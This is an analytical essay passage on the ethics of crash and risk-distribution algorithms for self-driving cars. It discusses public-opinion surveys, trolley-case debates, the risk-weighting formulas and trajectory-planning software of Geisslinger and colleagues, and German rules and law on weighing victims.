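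In a reply published alongside Bigman and Gray's paper, the Moral Machine researchers argued that the wording had favoured equality, because the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not. They said one could just as accurately describe the third car as one that will "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and fewer people would want it. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection in a second study, where the third option was a car that decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equality fell by 16 percentage points or more on half of the questions, but 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender and 88.8% wanted them to ignore fitness.

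The reply also drew on unpublished data from the Moral Machine. After their 13 decisions, users could move a slider for each trait, with equality in the middle. Among 585,531 users, the most common position for gender, fitness and social status was equality. For age, most still favoured the young. But each slider started at an estimate based on the user's earlier choices rather than in the middle, which may have held some people near their first answers. The researchers found the same pattern among users who had moved a given slider, but this doesn't fully remove the problem.

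The two sides agree more than they seem to. When people can choose equality, they mostly support the bans on weighing gender and physical constitution. The main dispute is about age, where people's answers depend on how the question is asked. People asked about a general policy tend to choose equal treatment, while people looking at a particular child tend to save the child. The policy question is closer to the programmer's task, because a programmer sets a policy, but the public will judge that policy after seeing a particular child.

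### From opinions to rules

Even a clear majority would not show that a rule is right. Keeling (2017) makes this case in *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, against an earlier Osnabrück simulator study that had different participants and whose researchers wanted cars to follow human judgments in similar situations. We cannot infer how cars ought to behave from how people behave. If the researchers think snap judgments determine what is right, they need to explain why. Drivers in a collision are under too much pressure to think well, but programmers have months, so we can reasonably expect them to decide better. Keeling would start from a developed moral theory, such as utilitarianism or contractualism.

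This is a good objection to copying drivers' choices, but it doesn't defend Rule 9. A utilitarian with months to think might well count years of life and reach the same age rule that the participants chose in four seconds. The objection is also weaker against the Moral Machine and Bigman and Gray, because participants in those studies were not in a hurry.

Armin Grunwald, who sat on the commission, objects more generally in Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?* that a survey after every serious crime would almost certainly favour the death penalty. In the same article, Silja Vöneky, a professor of international law at Freiburg, says that we have to measure moral intuitions against principles because prejudice affects them. More than 160 states have ratified the UN human rights treaties, and in her view these do not allow rules that rank human lives by kind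 or quality. In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), Harris accuses Awad and colleagues of "breathtakingly reckless assumptions", including that agreement among citizens gives moral permission to program cars accordingly.

This last charge is unfair, since Awad and colleagues say explicitly that the public's preferences should not necessarily decide policy. They claim that people will not buy driverless cars, or tolerate them on the road, if they find the rules unacceptable. An unpopular rule, such as one that makes cars sacrifice their passengers, could then cause more deaths than it prevented. But none of these experiments shows that the ban on weighing age would have this effect, because none measured whether people would refuse to buy or share the road with a car that ignores age. The nearest evidence is from Bigman and Gray's third study. They asked 993 Americans which of two cars should be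 allowed on the road, and 89.9% chose the one that considered the number of people but ignored their personal features.

Bergmann and colleagues take a middle position, using John Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. They think the commission should explain its rules, let people argue about them, and reconsider the rules if attitudes still do not change. That is a reasonable role for public opinion where the reasons are evenly balanced, as they arguably are for age, but it would be a poor way to settle the other traits. Participants in the two later Osnabrück studies spared women in about 60% of cases. Bigman and Gray suspect that a forced choice between black and white pedestrians would reveal racial bias, but that would be no reason to program the bias into a car.

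## Do trolley cases help to write rules for real cars, in law and in software?

Most of the cases so far assume that a car can determine with certainty who is in front of it and who will die if it turns. Real cars can't, because their sensors have blind spots and other people move unpredictably. The software can only estimate how likely each collision is and how badly it would hurt someone.

Nyholm and Smids (2016), in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*, doubt that trolley cases are a good model for crashes. They argue that reasoning about the risks in a crash differs in kind from reasoning about the certain outcomes in a trolley case, and that trolley cases leave out who is responsible for the danger. The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich goes further and calls extreme situations "a distraction" from everyday ones, such as how a car behaves at a crosswalk. He also doubts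 that cars will face many dilemmas, because a car slow enough to make a meaningful choice can usually avoid the crash, and one too fast to avoid it probably has too little control to choose.

### Values without probabilities

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies that a case can be useful even if it never happens. No real gas satisfies the ideal gas law, which assumes particles without size, yet we can learn a lot about real gases from it. In the same way, an idealised crash can show which features of an act matter morally.

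In one of Keeling's examples, a motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd on the pavement. The car can brake, in which case the motorcyclist will kill the pedestrians, or it can accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing the rider but sparing the crowd. If avoiding harm were all that mattered, the car would have to ram the motorcyclist. Keeling thinks it is permissible for the car to brake, so something else must matter too, such as the difference between killing people and letting them die.

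On his account, uncertainty adds a second problem but leaves the first one unchanged. Standard decision theory scores an act *a* by its expected value:

EV(*a*) = Σ P(ω) × u(*a*, ω)

Here ω is each way the world might be (the pedestrian steps out, or doesn't), P is the probability the car assigns to it, and u is the moral value of the result. Trolley cases help settle u, which a programmer needs whether or not outcomes are certain.

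This works well for rankings, such as people before property. It works less well for absolute bans, and Rule 9's ban on offsetting victims looks like one. Suppose a programmer gives the killing of an uninvolved person a value so low that no benefit can outweigh it. Then even a one-in-a-billion chance of such a killing would rule out a trip, so the car could never drive. If the value is merely very low, saving enough people will outweigh it, and the ban is no longer absolute. Trolley cases can't settle how likely a death must be before the ban applies, because the deaths in them are always certain.

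Keeling accepts that engineers cannot program verdicts on trolley cases directly into a car, because it may be uncertain how many people are at risk or how likely each is to survive. He wants the cases to inform the people who design the car. Basl and Behrends, in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly ask those who dismiss trolley cases to say exactly which difference from real driving makes them useless. Uncertainty is a fairly good answer when the proposed rule is an absolute ban. The wider dispute was still unresolved when Nyholm reviewed it in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem* (2023).

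### Room for a cyclist

An ordinary manoeuvre illustrates the critics' point. A car is overtaking a cyclist on its right while a truck drives on its left. A collision with the cyclist would mostly hurt the cyclist, while one with the truck would mostly hurt the car's passenger, so moving left or right shifts risk between the cyclist and the passenger.

The numbers below are invented. Harm is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, and a collision causes harm of 0.8 to the cyclist or 0.3 to the passenger. All figures are per million overtakings.

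| Position of the car | Hits cyclist | Hits truck | Risk to cyclist | Risk to passenger | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 4 | 1 | 3.2 | 0.3 | 3.5 |
| In the middle | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 |
| Closer to the truck | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Very close to the truck | 0.5 | 8 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

Suppose a car is overtaking a cyclist, with a truck on its other side. A car that protects only its passenger will drive close to the cyclist. One that avoids as many collisions as possible will stay in the middle, and one that minimises total harm will move towards the truck. On any single trip, probably nothing will happen, but over a billion overtakings, the first kind of car will hit 4,000 cyclists and the third will hit 1,000.

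Manufacturers have a reason to build cars that favour their occupants, since buyers want protection. In *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021) point to a 2014 Google patent on positioning a car in its lane to minimise its own exposure to risk. They also note that the European Union has banned bull bars, which make cars more dangerous to pedestrians, so regulators have already stopped one shift of risk onto others. Passengers may be less selfish than manufacturers fear. In an experiment by Krügel and Uhl on risky traffic situations, participants did not simply try to avoid collisions and were willing to take on some risk themselves for the benefit of other road users.

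In 2017 Lütge answered an interviewer's dilemmas one by one, but by 2021 he had changed his approach. In *AI4People*, a set of guidelines for the car industry, Lütge, Poszler and colleagues (2021) argue for moving away from the debate about dilemmas and discussing questions such as how much room to leave a cyclist. They say that a responsible balancing of risk "should be permitted for AVs at all times". The car should estimate harm from the type and speed of the road users and the angle of impact, and never from age or gender. So the cyclist gets more room because a bicycle offers little protection, whoever is riding it.

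This is more permissive than the Code, which only states that general harm reduction may be justifiable. It also doesn't get rid of dilemmas, because "at all times" includes the last second before a crash, when some of the probabilities are close to 1.

### The formula that Lütge co-wrote

Risk ethics studies how chances of harm may be spread among people. Geisslinger and colleagues use it to build a formula for choosing a car's path. The risk to each person is R = p × H, the probability of a collision times the estimated harm. They then consider three principles for sharing out the risks:

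- The Bayesian principle minimises the sum of everyone's risks.
- The equality principle minimises the differences between people's risks, added up over all pairs.
- The maximin principle minimises the worst harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.

Each of these fails on its own. The Bayesian principle ignores who bears the risk. The equality principle would rather let two people die for certain than give one of them a 1% chance of a scratch, because two deaths are equal. The maximin principle would rather injure any number of people almost fatally than accept a 1% chance of one death. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore add the three scores together, each multiplied by a weight:

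J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M

The car takes the path with the lowest J. They also discount later risks, since the car has more time to avoid them. They left the weights for later research.

They think trolley cases misrepresent driving, but they test the formula on two of them. The first four rows below give their results, which leave out the car's own passengers. The last two rows apply the formula to the commission's hillside case, with three children in the road, a 50% chance that each will die if the car brakes, and certain death for the driver if it goes over the cliff.

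| Choice | Sum of risks | Sum of differences | Worst harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill one person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Kill five people | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Kill one person | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Injure five people, harm 0.2 each | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Brake for the three children | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Drive over the cliff | 1 | 3 | 1 |

In the first case, only the sum of risks differs, so the car kills the one person if w_B is above zero. In the second case, the car injures the five, which agrees with Lütge's grazing example.

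The hillside case is more of a problem for Lütge. With equal weights the car brakes, because braking has the lower score, 4 against 5 for the cliff. But if w_B is more than three times w_E, the car drives over the cliff and kills its driver. His ban on sacrificing the driver therefore depends on weights that he and his co-authors left open.

### Scoring every path

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the formula into working software. Lütge was not an author, though the TUM institute for AI ethics to which he belongs helped to fund the work. The software repeats four steps many times during a drive:

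1. It generates a large number of possible paths and estimates the risk of each path to every road user.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels of validity. A path that exceeds a maximum acceptable risk drops to a lower level, and the car may use it only if nothing better is available. For instance, the car must stay behind a group of cyclists if overtaking them is too risky.
3. It calculates a cost for each path in the highest level available.
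4. It follows the cheapest path for one time step and then starts again.

A neural network predicts where other people will move, which gives the probability of a collision. For the harm, the software first estimates how abruptly each party's speed would change:

Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × relative speed

where m_A and m_B are the masses of the two parties. If a car of 1,500 kg hits a standing pedestrian of 75 kg at 50 km/h, the pedestrian's speed changes by about 48 km/h and the car's by about 2 km/h. The software then converts this into a probability of serious injury, using American crash data and separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles. It ignores age and gender.

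In normal driving, the software compares paths by lost time and discomfort as well as risk. A car that only minimised risk would never move, so this trade-off is necessary, though it may look callous. Once no valid path is left, the software compares the remaining paths by risk alone.

The 2022 version adds a fourth principle, responsibility, to the calculation. This principle gives less weight to the risk to people who caused the danger. It deducts part of the risk to pedestrians who break traffic rules, and also part of the risk to motorists in general, because their vehicles are heavy and fast. The deduction can never reach 100%, so the car always gives some weight to everyone's safety.

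This answers only a small part of Coca-Vila's objection about the ten people who run recklessly into the road. If either choice kills everyone in the car's path, the sum of risks favours sparing the elderly cyclist only when the deduction for each runner is above 90%. The software also can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is running for their life, as Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge.

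They tested the ethical version of the software in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios against a selfish version, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard version, which ignored risk. They gave the principles equal weights. Responsibility played no part, because the simulated road users did not react to the car. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical version put much less risk on other road users than the selfish one, especially on pedestrians and cyclists. The risk to the car was similar.

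In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish versions. Geisslinger and colleagues blame the small number of accidents and inaccuracies in their risk model, which is plausible. Still, the benefit to these most vulnerable people appears mainly in the software's own estimates, and the experiment doesn't establish that fewer pedestrians and cyclists would be hurt.

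The software can only protect people whom the car has recognised. *What Should AI See?* (Chan, Dardashti and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice that engineers make before any path planning begins. Suppose an image recognition system assigns a 60% probability to empty street and 40% to a dog. Standard software picks the likelier answer, street. But if missing a dog is twice as bad as falsely reporting one, the expected harm of answering "street" is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and that of answering "dog" is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so the system should report a dog. Someone has to decide how much worse it is to miss a person than to report one who isn't there, and the more weight they give to missing a person, the more often the car will brake needlessly. Chan and colleagues found no explicit mention of this problem in the recommendations of the ethics commissions, including the German one.

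A car's detection system can also make risk depend on personal features. Lütge and colleagues cite research in which detection systems were less likely to detect pedestrians with darker skin. They want companies to test for such differences, because a formula that ignores skin colour would still put those pedestrians at greater risk.

### Does Rule 9 forbid this?

*Risk Management Core* (Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues, 2024) is a proposal by engineers for managing the risks of automated cars. The engineers object that the Code prohibits risk assessments based on dilemma situations, and they name the 2021 formula as an example. They make this point in one sentence and quote Rule 9 without its part on general harm reduction.

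It fails as an objection to the whole approach. The formula ignores personal features, and its main use is in everyday traffic, where a car cannot avoid distributing risk. Giving a cyclist more room does not offset one person's death against another's. Rule 2 itself requires comparing total harm before a car may go on the road.

In an emergency, however, Salem and colleagues have a point. The 2021 paper explains the Bayesian principle by saying that a benefit to one person can outweigh a risk to another, which is very close to what the commission meant by offsetting. The same paper calls the sacrifice of innocent people incompatible with human dignity, but recommends a formula that would have the car kill one person to save five. It defends this with the commission's ex ante argument, which applies to the overtaking car. But the commission did not extend that argument to sacrificing one person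 for several, and the argument is much less convincing once the software puts the probability of hitting a particular person at 1.

Under the strict reading of Rule 9, the formula would need a further limit, such as a ban on steering towards someone who was safe if this will probably kill them. The maximum acceptable risk in the 2022 software is not enough, because the car may exceed it when no better path exists, which is when the ban matters most.

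Engineers can use trolley cases to check software, even if they don't expect cars to face them often. By setting the probabilities to 1, Geisslinger and colleagues revealed a consequence of their formula that would be hard to notice in 2,000 ordinary traffic scenes.

### What the German Act settles

The German Act on Autonomous Driving of July 2021 allows Level 4 vehicles in designated areas. A human supervisor must be able to switch the vehicle off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres, and the vehicle must be able to stop in the safest possible place if something goes wrong. Since a supervisor can hardly intervene in the last second before a crash, the Act also sets requirements for the software that avoids accidents. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, describe three:

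- It must aim to prevent and reduce harm.
- If harm is unavoidable, it must consider the importance of what is at stake, with human life first.
- If a danger to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it must not weigh people by personal characteristics.

These largely follow Rules 7 and 9, but they don't ban offsetting victims or protect uninvolved people. Kriebitz and colleagues criticise the Act for leaving three questions open. It doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether breaking a traffic rule counts as one. If it does, the deduction for rule-breakers in the 2022 software is illegal whenever lives are at stake. The Act also doesn't say whether a car may hit a jaywalker to spare someone who is obeying the law, and it is unclear whether a car may consider the number of people it would hit.

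On this last question, Kriebitz and colleagues find it plausible that the Act takes a Kantian view, given the commission's position and the Constitutional Court's rulings against offsetting lives. This reading of the statute is not necessarily Lütge's own moral view, but it is surprising from him because he had co-written the formula a year earlier. If the reading is right, a German car could not lawfully decide a case like the trolley problem by the sum of risks.

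They also do not mention a conflict between the Act, which puts life first, and the 2022 software, which has a single scale for serious injuries and deliberately avoids ranking death above a lifelong disability. The software's designers could reply that no car can predict which of the two will happen. That is a reasonable excuse for now, but it would weaken as predictions improved.

Kriebitz and colleagues want public authorities to answer these questions, because companies lack the moral legitimacy. They did not consider the matter urgent in 2022, since the Act mainly suited public transport and company fleets in limited areas. They expected it to become more important if private owners began to use such cars.

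European law gives manufacturers more to decide. Under a 2022 EU regulation cited by Salem and colleagues, the manufacturer defines the criteria for acceptable risk. Their imagined fleet of 1,000 driverless vans in Berlin shows what this involves. The vans are programmed to stop when a pedestrian is near a crosswalk, but someone who crosses a little way in front of the crosswalk doesn't trigger the rule, so the van keeps going. The invented figures are one such death a year in about eight million hours of driving. At that rate, the vans would be far more dangerous at crosswalks than human drivers, and the engineers would have to rewrite the rule so that the van predicts where people intend to cross. A trolley case wouldn't help here, because the right action is obvious and the difficulty is foreseeing the situation.
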